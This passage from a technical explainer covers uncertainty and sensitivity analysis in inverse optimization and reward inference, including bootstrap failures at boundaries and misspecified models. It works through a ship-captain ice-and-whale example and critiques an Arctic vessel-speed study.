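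This reassuring result does not hold for every constrained problem. Wang and colleagues also studied two means when the first is known to be no larger than the second. Suppose we assume that cargo captains put no more weight on ice than passenger captains, but the raw estimates are 1.7 from 25 cargo crossings and 1.3 from 75 passenger crossings. The constrained estimate pools the data and gives both groups 0.25 × 1.7 + 0.75 × 1.3 = 1.4.

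In such problems, the intervals for the two separate means can cover the truth either more or less often than their nominal level, and sometimes much less. One reason is that the constraint can only pull the lower mean's estimate down, and re-estimating on simulated data pulls it down again. The interval for the difference between the means is still conservative. An analyst who estimates several weights under several constraints therefore can't assume that a boundary makes the intervals conservative.

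### An interval of zero width

A wrong model is a worse problem than Andrews's effect. Suppose the captain's true weight is 0.4 and she prefers 13 knots, but the analyst assumes she prefers 12. She makes 100 crossings where r = 1, with the same noise of 3 knots. Her average speed is about 13 − 0.4 = 12.6 knots, so the raw estimate is about 12 − 12.6 = −0.6. Because weights can't be negative, the analyst reports 0.

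The resampled raw estimates vary around −0.6 with a standard error of 0.3. Only about 2% of them are positive, and the analyst replaces the rest with 0. Both ends of the 95% interval are therefore 0.

| Analysis of the same 100 crossings | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred speed 13 knots, weight at least 0 | 0.4 | 0 to 0.99 |
| Preferred speed 12 knots, weight at least 0 | 0 | 0 to 0 |
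| Preferred speed 12 knots, no restriction | −0.6 | −1.19 to −0.01 |

The data are consistent with any weight from 0 to about 1 under the right baseline, but the wrong baseline makes it look certain that the captain ignores the hazard. In repeated samples of 100 crossings, the restricted interval would contain the true weight of 0.4 about 8% of the time. With 400 crossings per sample, it would almost never contain the true weight, and 98% of the intervals would have zero width.

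Without the restriction, the interval contains only negative weights, which would mean the captain sails faster because of the hazard. If the baseline were right and the true weight were 0 or more, resampling would produce an interval from 0 to 0 in at most 2.5% of samples. In this example, such an interval is therefore evidence against the model, not of indifference. Pant and colleagues, by contrast, take extremely narrow intervals at the edge of the range as a sign of "strongly identified behavior".

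### Coverage in a simulated portfolio problem

In real data nobody knows the true weights, so measuring coverage requires a simulation. Cha, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Portfolio Optimization with Synthetic Investor Data*, simulated investors who divide their money among ten assets. Each investor weighs expected return against variance, trading costs and a penalty on assets with poor environmental, social and governance (ESG) scores. The researchers estimated the weights on these last three terms from the portfolios and computed 95% intervals with 500 parametric bootstrap samples. The table gives the results for ten types of investor, after a 30% rise in volatility or a 20% rise in trading costs.

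| Weight | Coverage, higher volatility | Coverage, higher trading costs | Median length of interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk aversion | 39.1% | 31.5% | 5.90 |
| Transaction cost | 32.2% | 35.0% | 0 |
| ESG penalty | 73.4% | 70.5% | 1.06 |

A typical bootstrap interval for risk aversion spanned more than half the range of true values, which ran from 1 to 10, yet the intervals missed the true value about two times in three. For transaction cost, at least half the intervals had zero width. One possible reason is that the researchers searched over a grid of candidate values, so resampled estimates that differed by less than the grid spacing landed on the same point. Another may be that the cost weight could not fall below zero, which was the true weight for some investors.

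The averages hide large differences between investor types. The transaction-cost intervals covered the true value more than 97% of the time for one type and never for another.

Another table in the same paper reports different coverage, 1.0 for transaction cost and 0.0 for both risk aversion and the ESG penalty. This table used 200 resamples of the data instead of 500 simulated data sets, but Cha and colleagues do not reconcile the two sets of figures. They write that coverage is close to 95% in most regimes, which neither table supports.

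The second table does help explain the failure for risk aversion, because the estimates were too high by 4.3 on average, and a percentile interval, like a standard error, cannot reveal such a bias. Cha and colleagues attribute the bias among cautious investors partly to the difficulty of telling whether an investor is extremely risk-averse or holds a portfolio at the limit of what is allowed.

### Repairing the bootstrap at a boundary

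Subsampling draws m of the n crossings without replacement, with m much smaller than n. Each subsample is itself a small sample from the real population. Horowitz reports that the method works under much weaker conditions than the bootstrap.

The captain who ignores the hazard has made 10,000 crossings, and by bad luck the raw estimate is 0.03, one standard error above zero. Only 16% of full-size resamples give an estimate of 0, when the correct share is half. In subsamples of 100 crossings, the standard error is 0.3, so an error of 0.03 hardly matters and 46% of the estimates are 0.

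Subsampling can mislead when her true weight is small but positive. If the weight is 0.06, two standard errors above zero, an estimate from all 10,000 crossings would be 0 only about 2% of the time. Estimates from subsamples of 100 would be 0 about 42% of the time, because 100 crossings are too few to reliably distinguish 0.06 from 0. Subsampling works when the true weight is zero or far above it.

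The bootstrap can also fail when the data only confine a weight to a range, as when a shipping manager's choices show only that her ice weight is between ⅓ and ½. *Invalidity of the Bootstrap and the m Out of n Bootstrap*, by Andrews and Han, shows that bootstrapping the endpoints of such a range is not valid in general, even with resamples smaller than the original dataset.

Cavaliere, Georgiev and Zanelli (2024), in *Parameters on the Boundary in Predictive Regression*, move the boundary instead. Suppose the true weight is 0, the lowest value allowed, and the estimate is 0.3. The bootstrap then uses 0.3 as the true weight, which puts it inside the allowed range rather than on the edge. Moving the boundary up to 0.3 for the resampled estimates puts it back on the edge. Their method shifts the boundary by an amount that depends on the data, and they prove that the resulting tests are valid.

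*Inference Under Random Limit Bootstrap Measures* (Cavaliere and Georgiev, 2019) shows that bootstrap tests can still have the right error rate when the bootstrap distribution does not converge to a fixed limit as the sample grows. An analyst may therefore be able to test whether a weight is zero even where the bootstrap distribution does not match how the estimate varies across samples.

### Other ways to report uncertainty

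Several methods do not rely on the bootstrap distribution of the estimate. The next table applies them to the captain with the wrong baseline, whose true weight is 0.4. The raw estimate of her weight is −0.6, with a standard error of 0.3. All the methods assume that her preferred speed is 12 knots.

| Method | Weights reported |
|---|---|
| Percentile interval from resampled crossings | 0 to 0 |
| Percentile interval from simulated crossings | 0 to 0.59 |
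| Inverted test on the raw estimate | None |
| Inverted likelihood-ratio test | 0 to 0.19 |
| Bayesian posterior with a flat prior | 0 to 0.32 |
| All weights within 10% of the best fit | 0 to 0.54 |

To invert a test, the analyst checks whether the observed data would be surprising under each candidate weight and keeps the weights for which they wouldn't be. In the third row, a raw estimate of −0.6 would be too surprising even if the weight were 0, so the analyst rejects every candidate and the interval is empty. An empty interval correctly indicates that the model doesn't fit.

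Feldman and Cousins faced the same problem in physics, with signals that can't be negative. Their method compares how well each candidate value fits the data with how well the best permitted value does. The interval is then never empty, but this removes the warning that an empty interval would give.

A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior distribution over the permitted weights and updates it with the data. The posterior spreads its probability over a range of positive weights, even when the best estimate is exactly 0. Here, it assigns only 2% probability to weights above 0.4. The result depends on the prior.

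The last row lists every weight whose total suboptimality gap is at most 10% above the lowest attainable. If the captain had sailed only in open water, this list would include every possible ice weight, which would reveal the lack of information. But the analyst has to choose the tolerance, and at 5% the list would stop at 0.31 and exclude the true weight. The list also has no stated coverage and does not shrink to a single value as data accumulate. With 400 crossings and the same average speed, it would stay the same, while the simulated-crossings interval would narrow to about 0 to 0.3 and exclude the true weight.

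With several risks, the analyst should report which combinations of weights fit the data, because separate intervals can mislead. If the data show only that a + 2b = 4, the ice weight a can be anything from 0 to 4 and the whale weight b anything from 0 to 2, but a = 4 and b = 2 cannot both hold. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses ellipsoids to bound all the weights jointly. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) treats the reward as only partially identified and develops inference for quantities that are identified under a stated normalisation.

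An analyst can also use the resampled estimates to check whether the bootstrap is working. *Bootstrap Diagnostic Tests* (Cavaliere, Fanelli and Georgiev, 2025) presents a test based on the fact that these estimates should follow a normal distribution if the usual assumptions hold. A weight on the boundary is one of several conditions that distort this distribution. The test measures how far the estimates' distribution is from a normal one, for example by the largest difference between their cumulative probabilities. For the captain with the wrong baseline, about 98% of the resampled weights are exactly 0, so this difference is 0.5. With 100 resamples, a difference above about 0.14 is significant at the 5% level.

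Computing an interval only if the model passes a check normally distorts the interval's coverage. Cavaliere, Fanelli and Georgiev avoid this by limiting the number of resamples relative to the size of the data set. If the assumptions hold, the result of the check then depends almost entirely on the random resampling rather than on the data, so the check doesn't favour unusual data sets.

The test can't detect every wrong model. Suppose a captain has a true weight of 2.5 and prefers 13 knots, but the analyst again assumes 12. The estimate is 1.5, the resampled weights follow a normal curve, and the interval runs from 0.91 to 2.09. Nothing in the bootstrap distribution shows that the estimate is too low by 1. The analyst would have to vary the assumed baseline to find out.

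## Sensitivity tests

A sensitivity test changes an assumption, the agent, the environment or a weight, then recomputes the results that depend on it. A bootstrap does not do this, because it resamples the data and keeps the analyst's assumptions fixed. The table lists six sensitivity tests.

| Test | What the analyst changes | What the analyst recomputes | What a pass shows | What a pass cannot show |
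|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other forms, scales and baselines | The shape or units of a risk, or the preferred speed | The weights | The weights do not depend on that choice | That any of the versions is right |
| Constraints | A limit on the agent's choices | The weights and the fit | The limit was slack in the data | That no unrecorded limit was binding |
| Rationality | How consistent the agent is | The ratios between weights | The ratios survive that kind of error | That the agent errs in that way |
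| Simulated agents | The agent, for one with known weights | The weights | The method works if the model holds | That the model holds for the real agent |
| Held-out environments | The conditions | The predicted choices | The model predicts well there | That the weights are the agent's own |
| Changed weights | The fitted weights | The behaviour | The weight matters within the model | That the data support the weight |

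### Other forms, scales and baselines

Suppose a captain who prefers 12 knots sails at 9 knots in ice of grade r = 2. With the usual penalty, w·r·v, her weight w is 1.5. If the analyst lets the penalty grow with the square of speed, as ½·k·r·v², her best speed is 12/(1 + k·r), and k is about 0.17. The two coefficients have different units, so they cannot be compared directly. A fair comparison uses a quantity with the same meaning in both versions, such as the marginal penalty at 9 knots, which is 3 per knot in each. The predictions differ in ice of grade 3, where the linear penalty gives 7.5 knots and the squared penalty gives 8.

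Changing the units of a hazard should change only the units of its weight. If the predicted speeds change too, a penalty or a normalisation is influencing the result. Suppose the weights are normalised to sum to 1, with α on ice and 1 − α on whales. The captain does 10 knots where ice is 3 and whales are 1, from which the model infers that α is 0.5 and predicts 10 knots where ice is 1 and whales are 3. If the analyst counts whales in pairs, the inferred α becomes 0.6 and the prediction rises to 10.8 knots.

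### The sensitivity matrix

For small errors, a formula gives the shift in the estimates without a new fit. Isaiah Andrews, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro published it in 2017. It applies to estimators that bring a list of differences between data and model, called moments, as close to zero as possible. For a captain with weight a on ice x and weight b on whales y, each crossing supplies one moment:

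g = v − 12 + a·x + b·y

Let G hold the rates at which the moments change with the weights, and let W hold the importance that the analyst gives to each moment. The sensitivity matrix is

Λ = −(GᵀWG)⁻¹GᵀW

If a violated assumption changes the moments by d at the true weights, the estimates shift by about Λ·d.

The two crossings that identified weights of 2 and 1 are at (x, y) = (1, 2) and (2, 1). They give as many moments as weights, so W drops out and Λ = −G⁻¹. The first two columns of numbers below are Λ, and the last is their sum.

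| | 1 knot faster than the model where x = 1, y = 2 | 1 knot faster where x = 2, y = 1 | 1 knot faster on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in a | +0.33 | −0.67 | −0.33 |
| Shift in b | −0.67 | +0.33 | −0.33 |

The last column applies if the captain prefers 13 knots and the analyst assumes 12, which gives estimates of 1.67 and 0.67. If the second crossing had x = 2 and y = 4.1, so that the hazards almost moved together, the same mistake would lower a by 21 and raise b by 10.

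*Sensitivity to Calibrated Parameters* (2020) extends the approach to parameters that the analyst fixes before fitting, such as the preferred speed. *Sensitivity Analysis for Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2024) covers fixed parameters in models of sequential choices and adds a global sensitivity analysis to the local one.

These calculations qualify some reassuring theorems. Cha and colleagues argue that if an analyst replaces a curved trading cost with a straight line that is never wrong by more than ε, the error in the estimates is at most proportional to ε. The usefulness of this guarantee depends on the constant of proportionality, which is small for the captain's well-chosen crossings and huge for the others. *Dynamic Inverse Optimization under Drift and Shocks* (2025) derives a relation that gives the constant. A known matrix times the error in the weights equals the residual at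 the fitted weights minus the residual at the true ones. The error is therefore at most the size of that difference divided by the matrix's smallest singular value. For the captain, this division multiplies a residual by at most 1 with the good pair of crossings and by up to 51 with the poor pair.

The matrix doesn't reveal how robust an estimate is at a boundary. For the earlier captain, who averages 12.6 knots where r = 1, an assumed preference for 12 knots gives a weight of 0. Raising the assumed preference to 12.5 knots still gives 0, so the local sensitivity is zero and the estimate looks robust. But raising it to 13 knots gives a weight of 0.4. Near a boundary, the analyst therefore has to change the baseline by a realistic amount and refit the model.

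### Limits and missing options

Suppose a captain under a 10-knot limit sails at 10 knots where r = 1 and at 9 where r = 2. A weight of 1.5 explains both speeds. If the analyst removes the limit from the model, least squares gives a weight of 1.6, and the predicted speeds are off by 0.4 and 0.2 knots. The worse fit is evidence that the limit was binding.

Adding a limit is riskier. If the analyst assumes the agent was ordered to keep exposure at or below 18, then its choice of 9 knots where r = 2 is consistent with any risk weight from 0 to 1.5. An analyst can explain any choice by placing a limit exactly where the agent stopped, so the limit needs independent evidence, such as a written order.

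For linear programmes, Chan and colleagues measure fit with ρ, which resembles the R² of regression. It is 1 minus the distance from the observed choice to the constraint that explains it, divided by the average distance to all the constraints. The shipping manager's records show 5.9 thousand tonnes through the ice and 4.2 thousand past the whales. If the cargo requirement explains her choice, she gives the two routes equal weight and ρ is 0.98. If the capacity of the icy route explains it, she seeks out ice and ρ is 0.97, so two opposite accounts of her motives fit almost equally well.

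An analyst can also be wrong about which options the agent had. Suppose three routes take equally long and have ice exposures of 3, 5 and 6. The route with an exposure of 3 is closed, so a captain who dislikes ice takes the one with 5. The table shows what an analyst using the maximum-entropy model would infer from that choice.

| Routes the analyst believes were open | Estimated weight on ice |
|---|---|
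| 5 and 6 (correct) | Positive, with no upper limit |
| 3, 5 and 6 | −0.23 |
| 3 and 5 | Negative, with no lower limit |

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied such errors in simulations. A simulated person picked the best path across a grid from one list of paths, and a robot inferred her reward assuming she had a different list. The reward depended on lava, a goal and the time taken. Regret is how much less true reward the robot got than a robot given her actual list, so it is negative if the first robot did better.

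| Robot's list compared with hers | Who had the best path | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, all from hers | Both | 0.04 |
| Longer, including all of hers | Both | −0.04 |
| Partly different | Both | −0.001 |
| Longer, including all of hers | Robot only | 0.23 |
| Partly different | Robot only | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, but in the last row a single case reached 24.7. That row is the only one where the person's choice can be the worst on the robot's list, which leads the robot to infer the opposite of what she wants. The same thing happens in the captain's case when the analyst lists only 3 and 5. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest erring towards long lists. Adding the route with 6 makes the captain's error much smaller, though the sign is still wrong.

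The random lists give little evidence of how often people overlook options in practice. In another test, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, because people tend to take "goal" to mean the end. This small mismatch caused a regret of 0.67.

### The assumed degree of rationality

In the maximum-entropy model, a number β multiplies every value before the model turns values into probabilities. A higher β means a more consistent agent. The captain who took an icy route with 2 units of exposure on 20% of voyages, and otherwise an open route with 2 days of delay, had a weight of 1.69 at β = 1. The weight falls to 1.35 at β = 2 and rises to 2.39 at β = 0.5, so the estimate fails the sensitivity test. More varied voyages make it possible to estimate the weight without assuming a value for β. If she also takes the icy route half the time when the open route means 3 days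 of delay, she is indifferent between 2 units of exposure and 3 days. One unit is then worth 1.5 days whatever β is, and combining this weight with her choices on the earlier voyages gives β = 1.39.

Skalse and Abate (2022) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a wrong β rescales the reward but never changes how it ranks policies, both in the maximum-entropy model and in the similar Boltzmann-rational one. No other error about behaviour is certain to preserve the ranking. The proof allows the whole reward to rescale, but an analyst who fixes both β and one coefficient prevents this, as the captain's three weights show.

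Other errors about the agent's behaviour also distort the ratios. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) reports simulations in which the observer knew the learner's choice probabilities exactly but used the wrong curve to convert them into values. This left an error that no amount of data could have removed. For example, under the logistic curve, choosing an option 99% of the time implies a difference in value 3.3 times as large as choosing it 80% of the time, while under the normal curve the difference is 2.8 times as large.

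*Human irrationality* (2021) compares inference that assumes the person's actual type of irrationality with inference that always assumes a Boltzmann-rational person. Assuming the wrong type harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself did. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because a better one lies beyond her planning horizon. Under the Boltzmann assumption, her choice implies that the nearby reward is almost as good.

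An analyst can therefore vary the type of error as well as its amount. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) provides a family of forward models with separate settings for biased beliefs, imperfect knowledge of the environment and the flexibility of decisions. If a risk weight stays the same across such a family, none of those errors can account for it, but an error the family leaves out still could.

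### How much a wrong model can cost

The weaker of Skalse and Abate's two standards requires only that an inferred reward have the same best policies as the true one. Under this standard, the Boltzmann-rational model tolerates any agent who takes every action at least occasionally and the best ones most often, while the model of a perfectly optimal agent tolerates no error. The standard is too weak for risk weights, because captains with weights of 1.5 and 5 can share a best policy.

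Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the error in an inferred reward by its distance from the true reward. Shaping or rescaling a reward doesn't change this distance, which is 0 for rewards that rank all policies the same way and 1 for rewards that rank them in exactly the opposite order. For the Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy models, they prove that the error is at most ε if and only if the agent behaves as the model would predict for some reward within ε of the true one.

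Tiny mistakes can break that condition. If the assumed discount factor differs from the true one by any amount, the distance can reach 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the rewards. This is due to shaping. Suppose the captain's penalty is again 1 for each day she stays in ice, but is shaped with a potential of −100 there. At a discount factor of 0.9, the shaped reward is −90 for entering, +9 for each day she stays and +100 for leaving, and a one-day stay is worth −0.9 under both rewards. If her discount factor is really 0.91, the stay is worth −0.91 under the plain penalty but +1.00 under the shaped reward, so she would enter the ice if she followed the shaped reward. A similar argument applies to transition probabilities.

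These are worst cases over every possible reward. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the set of rewards may rule them out, provided the set still includes the true reward. For example, if the number of days in ice is the only ice feature, the inferred weight changes gradually as the error in the discount factor grows, as it did for the captain who makes up half of every delay.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study rewards with a limited set of parameters. They measure the error in the behaviour model by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. Their first theorem shows that, when actions are continuous, some demonstrator can differ arbitrarily little from the assumed model and still produce a squared error in the parameters of more than half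 the largest possible. But the proof changes the probabilities of exactly the actions in the data. For example, a captain recorded at 9.00 knots would have to be likely to sail at 9.00 knots and very unlikely to sail at 9.01.

Their second theorem excludes such cases by requiring strong log-concavity. This means that the log-probability of any action, plotted against the parameters, curves downwards by at least some amount c in every state. The expected squared error is then at most

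(2/c) × the average KL divergence

Suppose a captain always meets r = 1, her speeds have noise of 3 knots, and she prefers 13 knots but the analyst assumes 12. The divergence is 1/18, or 0.056, and c is 1/9, so the squared error in the inferred weight is at most 1. The actual error is 1, which is enough to turn a weight of 1.5 into 0.5. A divergence that seems negligible relative to the noise can therefore make the inferred weight badly wrong. The assumption also fails in open water, where c is zero because speed does not depend on w.

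Hong and colleagues tested the relationship on three small grids and on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft. The simulated players misunderstood the physics, were short-sighted, or were still learning. The researchers also recorded ten people playing, trained a policy to imitate them, and moved the assumed model step by step from near-optimal play towards that policy. In every case, the error in the inferred reward shrank as the model of behaviour improved. Each task had only one unknown, such as the position of the landing pad, so the experiments did not test whether an error in one weight can cause an error in another.

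Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a unique best-fitting reward, leave log-concavity largely unexamined, and measure error by the distance between parameters, which can be large even when two rewards rank policies identically. These objections are much weaker for a short list of named risks with one coefficient fixed, because the analyst wants to know the size of each weight. The captain's example suggests that the constant c is a bigger concern.

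Recent work separates the sources of error more clearly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* distinguishes an agent who does not follow the assumed model from an estimator too crude to represent one who does. If the agent does not follow the model, the fitted reward is still well defined but may not be the agent's own. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) bounds the effect of wrong beliefs about hidden states by a term separate from sampling error. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that if some reward close to the expert's own explains her behaviour, the learned reward transfers to new environments about as well as she does, apart from sampling error. Skalse and Abate found much the same condition necessary, and the data alone cannot confirm that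 it holds.

### Simulated agents with known weights

In a recovery test, the analyst simulates agents with chosen weights under the recorded conditions, then checks whether the method returns those weights. The test exposes programming errors, local minima and correlated hazards. The simulated agents usually obey the model by construction, a weakness that researchers on inverse problems call an "inverse crime".

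Suppose one hazard is absent, the other has an intensity of 2, and the two weights must sum to one. A simulated captain with a weight of 0.2 on the absent hazard sails at 10.4 knots, and the method correctly returns 0.2. The method is correct for every captain whose weights sum to one, so the artefact described earlier appears only if the analyst also simulates captains whose weights do not sum to one. For example, the method assigns 0.7 to the absent hazard whenever the other has a weight of 0.3, whatever the absent hazard's true weight.

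*ParetoEnsembles.jl* (2026) applies this lesson to a model of blood clotting. The researchers changed six reaction rates by 30% before generating the data, then fitted ten other parameters while treating the original rates as known. The fitted curves still followed the data closely because the ten parameters had absorbed much of the error, but their estimates were more scattered and more biased than under the correct model.

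The tests should also vary the simulated noise. *Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference* (2026) describes two kinds. In the first, the observer sees the agent's best choice with an error, so a captain's speeds would scatter equally in all ice. In the second, the weights themselves vary before the agent chooses, so the speeds would scatter three times as widely at r = 3 as at r = 1.

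*Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) tests wrong lists of reward features in a simulation where one agent learns from an estimate of another's reward. The researchers left out interaction terms, added two or five irrelevant ones, or froze the three largest state-cost coefficients, which made up 80% of the total, at their true values. With those coefficients frozen, the method scored −141, against −153 for a baseline, but an analyst of real choices would not know the true values.

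### Held-out environments

Testing the fitted weights on held-out choices guards against overfitting. But if the analyst holds out crossings at random, they resemble the rest, and weights of 4 and 0 predict them as well as the true weights of 2 and 1 wherever the two hazards occur in their usual proportion. Holding out a whole region or season is a harder test if its mix of hazards differs from the rest. Lazzati and Metelli consider a still harder case, in which the new environment also imposes a limit that the expert never faced.

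Accurate predictions may not depend on the weights. Suppose a captain's speeds have noise with a standard deviation of 3 knots and she never meets ice above r = 0.2. A weight of 1.5 changes her speed by at most 0.3 knots, so setting it to zero raises the mean squared error from 9 to no more than 9.09. The analyst should therefore report the model's accuracy both with the fitted weights and with the weights set to zero. A failed prediction is also hard to interpret, since the captain may have kept the same weights but changed her preferred speed.

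### Doubling a weight

The last test leaves the data aside. The analyst changes a fitted weight, solves the forward problem again and looks at how far the behaviour moves. Suppose the weights on ice and whales are θ and 1 − θ, and the analyst doubles the weight on ice. The two numbers now sum to 1 + θ, so rescaling them to sum to one gives

new weight on ice = 2θ/(1 + θ)
new weight on whales = (1 − θ)/(1 + θ)

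The weight on ice rises by θ(1 − θ)/(1 + θ). This increase reaches a maximum of 0.17 at θ = 0.41 and is zero at θ = 0 and θ = 1. The next table shows the effect for a captain who prefers 12 knots and sails where the ice value is 3 and the whale value is 1.

| θ | θ after doubling and rescaling | Speed before | Speed after | Speed if the ice weight doubles and the whale weight stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
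| 0.10 | 0.18 | 10.80 | 10.64 | 10.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 10.00 | 9.67 | 8.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.947 | 9.20 | 9.11 | 6.50 |
| 0.999 | 0.9995 | 9.002 | 9.001 | 6.005 |

At θ = 0.999, the speed changes by a thousandth of a knot. Doubling always adds 0.69 to the logit η, but a change of that size barely moves a weight this close to its limit. The test therefore has almost no power here, and would give almost the same answer for any captain with that estimate. The small change is not evidence that the result is robust, or that the captain hardly responds to ice, since the last column shows that her speed in the model depends heavily on the ice weight.

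Even in the middle of the range, the result combines two changes. At θ = 0.5, the higher weight on ice slows the ship by 0.5 knots, and the lower weight on whales speeds it up by 0.17. Where ice and whales are equally intense, the two effects cancel. Where ice has intensity 1 and whales have intensity 3, doubling the captain's concern about ice speeds the ship up from 10 to 10.33 knots.

The speed may also stay the same because a limit is binding. Under an 8-knot limit, every captain in the table would travel at 8 knots before and after rescaling.

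Changing one coefficient while holding the others fixed avoids mixing their effects, but the model must then allow weights that do not sum to one. If the weights must sum to one, the analyst can instead move an estimate far from the edge of its range. For example, replacing a weight of 0.999 with equal weights visibly raises the predicted speed, from 9 to 10 knots.

Both versions compare the model only with itself, so neither shows whether the estimate is right. To check that, the analyst has to compare the new prediction with the recorded speeds. If the captain averages 9 knots over 100 crossings, with a standard deviation of 3 knots, the standard error is 0.3 knots, and the speed predicted with equal weights is more than three standard errors from the average. With only four crossings, the standard error is 1.5 knots, and the analyst cannot rule out equal weights.

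## A complete application: ship speeds in the Arctic

The ship-speed study by Pant and colleagues combines a penalised objective, weights that sum to one, a gap-minimising fit and a bootstrap. Readers can check several of its conclusions against the published tables.

### The records

Ships broadcast their identity, position and speed through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). The study uses about 14.3 million of these records from 523 ships in the Chukchi and Beaufort Seas, north of Alaska, between July and October in 2010–2019. Tugs and towing vessels account for 70% of the records and cargo ships for 14%. The average speed is 1.44 knots and the median is 0, because so many ships were not moving.

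The researchers added a baseline speed, an ice concentration, a whale density and a safe speed to each record.

The baseline is the usual speed of a ship of that type in those conditions. Pant, Fernandez and Sahoo (2026), in *A Gradient Boosted Mixed-Model Machine Learning Framework for Vessel Speed*, had already built a model to predict it from distance to the coast, water depth, wind, ice, course changes, ship type and navigational status. The model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees and adjusts for the individual ship, the grid cell and the day. For the Arctic study, they predicted each year's speeds from data for the other nine years.

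The whale densities come from Pant, Fernandez and Sahoo (2025), in *Spatio-temporal Shared-Field Modeling of Beluga and Bowhead Whale Sightings*. They used 10,592 sightings from aerial surveys to estimate how the density of sightings varies with distance to the coast, sea temperature, month, year and location.

The safe speed falls as ice cover increases, from 19 knots in open water to 5 knots where ice covers half the surface and 4 knots where it covers all of it. This speed curve comes from *Calculation of fuel consumption per mile for various ship types* (2014), a report by the Hamburg Ship Model Basin (HSVA).

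### The objective and the fit

For a candidate speed v, the captain's assumed cost per hour is

½(v − μ)²/c₁ + θ_W·D·(v + vᵐ)/c₂ + θ_I·[I·v² + (v − v_safe)₊²]/c₃

Here μ is the baseline speed, D is the whale density and I is the ice concentration. The first term penalises departures from the baseline speed. In the second term, D·v represents the chance of meeting whales and D·vᵐ represents the noise that disturbs them. The third term penalises speed in ice and adds an extra penalty above the safe speed. The subscript + sets this extra penalty to zero below the safe speed.

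The weights θ_W on whales and θ_I on ice cannot be negative and must sum to one. The constants c₁, c₂ and c₃ are 95th percentiles that put the three terms on a similar scale.

The researchers multiplied each record's cost by the time since the ship's previous report, so longer intervals count for more. They compared the observed speed with every speed from 0 to 40 knots in half-knot steps. They then chose the weights that minimised the total suboptimality gap plus a penalty that pulls the weights towards equality. The search also started from neutral values. They fitted a separate pair of weights for each of 14 ship types, then repeated the process for each of 14 navigational statuses, such as "at anchor".

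They re-estimated the weights on 300 bootstrap samples of about one million records each to calculate the intervals. They sampled short tracks rather than single records, kept each group's share roughly constant, and started every search from the full-data estimate.

### The estimates

The table shows nine of the 14 ship types. Speeds are averages in knots, and the last column is the correlation between observed and predicted speeds.

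| Ship type | Whale weight, all records | Whale weight, bootstrap (95% interval) | Observed speed | Predicted speed | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tug and tow | 0.52 | 0.50 (0.28–0.72) | 1.24 | 1.09 | 0.80 |
| Cargo | 0.23 | 0.22 (0.00–0.43) | 1.30 | 1.39 | 0.89 |
| Fishing | 0.0001 | 0.00 (0.00–0.00) | 2.07 | 1.43 | 0.59 |
| Passenger | 0.0001 | 0.00 (0.00–0.00) | 1.90 | 1.37 | 0.92 |
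| Tanker | 0.996 | 0.95 (0.70–1.00) | 1.67 | 1.84 | 0.92 |
| Pleasure craft | 0.999 | 0.98 (0.76–1.00) | 5.93 | 2.72 | 0.68 |
| Cruise ship | 0.06 | 0.38 (0.00–1.00) | 10.61 | 4.46 | 0.88 |
| Search and rescue | 0.003 | 0.46 (0.00–1.00) | 6.65 | 3.52 | 0.47 |
| Service ship | 0.28 | 0.49 (0.00–1.00) | 4.38 | 4.35 | 0.28 |

The correlation was 0.81 both over all records and when the researchers grouped them by navigational status. Ships under way using their engines, which make up 77% of the records, had a whale weight of 0.27.

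The researchers then doubled each weight in turn and rescaled both weights to sum to one. Doubling the whale weight hardly changed the predicted speeds, and most of the larger changes were increases, of 0.09 knots for service ships and 0.03 knots for cargo and cruise ships. Doubling the ice weight slowed service ships by 0.06 knots and tugs and cargo ships by 0.02 knots. The median change was zero for every ship type in both tests.

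### How the researchers interpret the results

Pant and colleagues sort the ship types into three main patterns. Fishing, passenger and unspecified ships respond almost entirely to ice. The researchers explain that fishing ships follow a corridor where ice is consistently heavy, while passenger and unspecified ships rarely meet whales. Tankers and pleasure craft put nearly all their weight on whales because they sail where whales are more common. Tugs meet both ice and whales on long routes and balance the two.

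They treat the narrow intervals as a sign that the weights are well identified, and say the wide ones, such as those for cruise and service ships, reflect either varied behaviour or too little information.

They conclude from the doubling tests that ice is the main influence on speed and whales are a secondary one. They add that policies which only raise the penalty for speed near whales may have limited effect.

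They list three main limitations. The model treats each speed as a separate decision and ignores route planning. It may leave out economic incentives, regulations and the preferences of individual operators. The intervals do not fully reflect uncertainty in the environmental data, especially in the whale densities.

The analysis from here on is this text's own, not the researchers', and uses their published figures.

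### Why so many weights are near 0 or 1

Both risk penalties rise with speed, so the model can only predict speeds at or below the baseline, apart from rounding. The baseline is an average, and many ships sail faster. Because the weights must sum to one, the model slows every moving ship that meets both hazards, even if its captain ignores them. In 11 of the 14 ship types, ships sail faster on average than the model predicts. For cruise ships the difference is more than six knots, though a baseline that is too low may explain part of it.

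If ships sail faster than the model predicts at every allowed weight, the gap is smallest when all the weight is on the penalty that rises less steeply with speed. Suppose a captain ignores both hazards and sails at her baseline of 8 knots, in constant ice and whale conditions. This example scales both penalties to equal 1 at 8 knots and omits the penalty for exceeding the safe speed. The next table shows how fast each penalty rises at 8 knots.

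| Exponent m | Rise in whale penalty per knot | Rise in ice penalty per knot | Where the weight goes |
|---|---|---|---|
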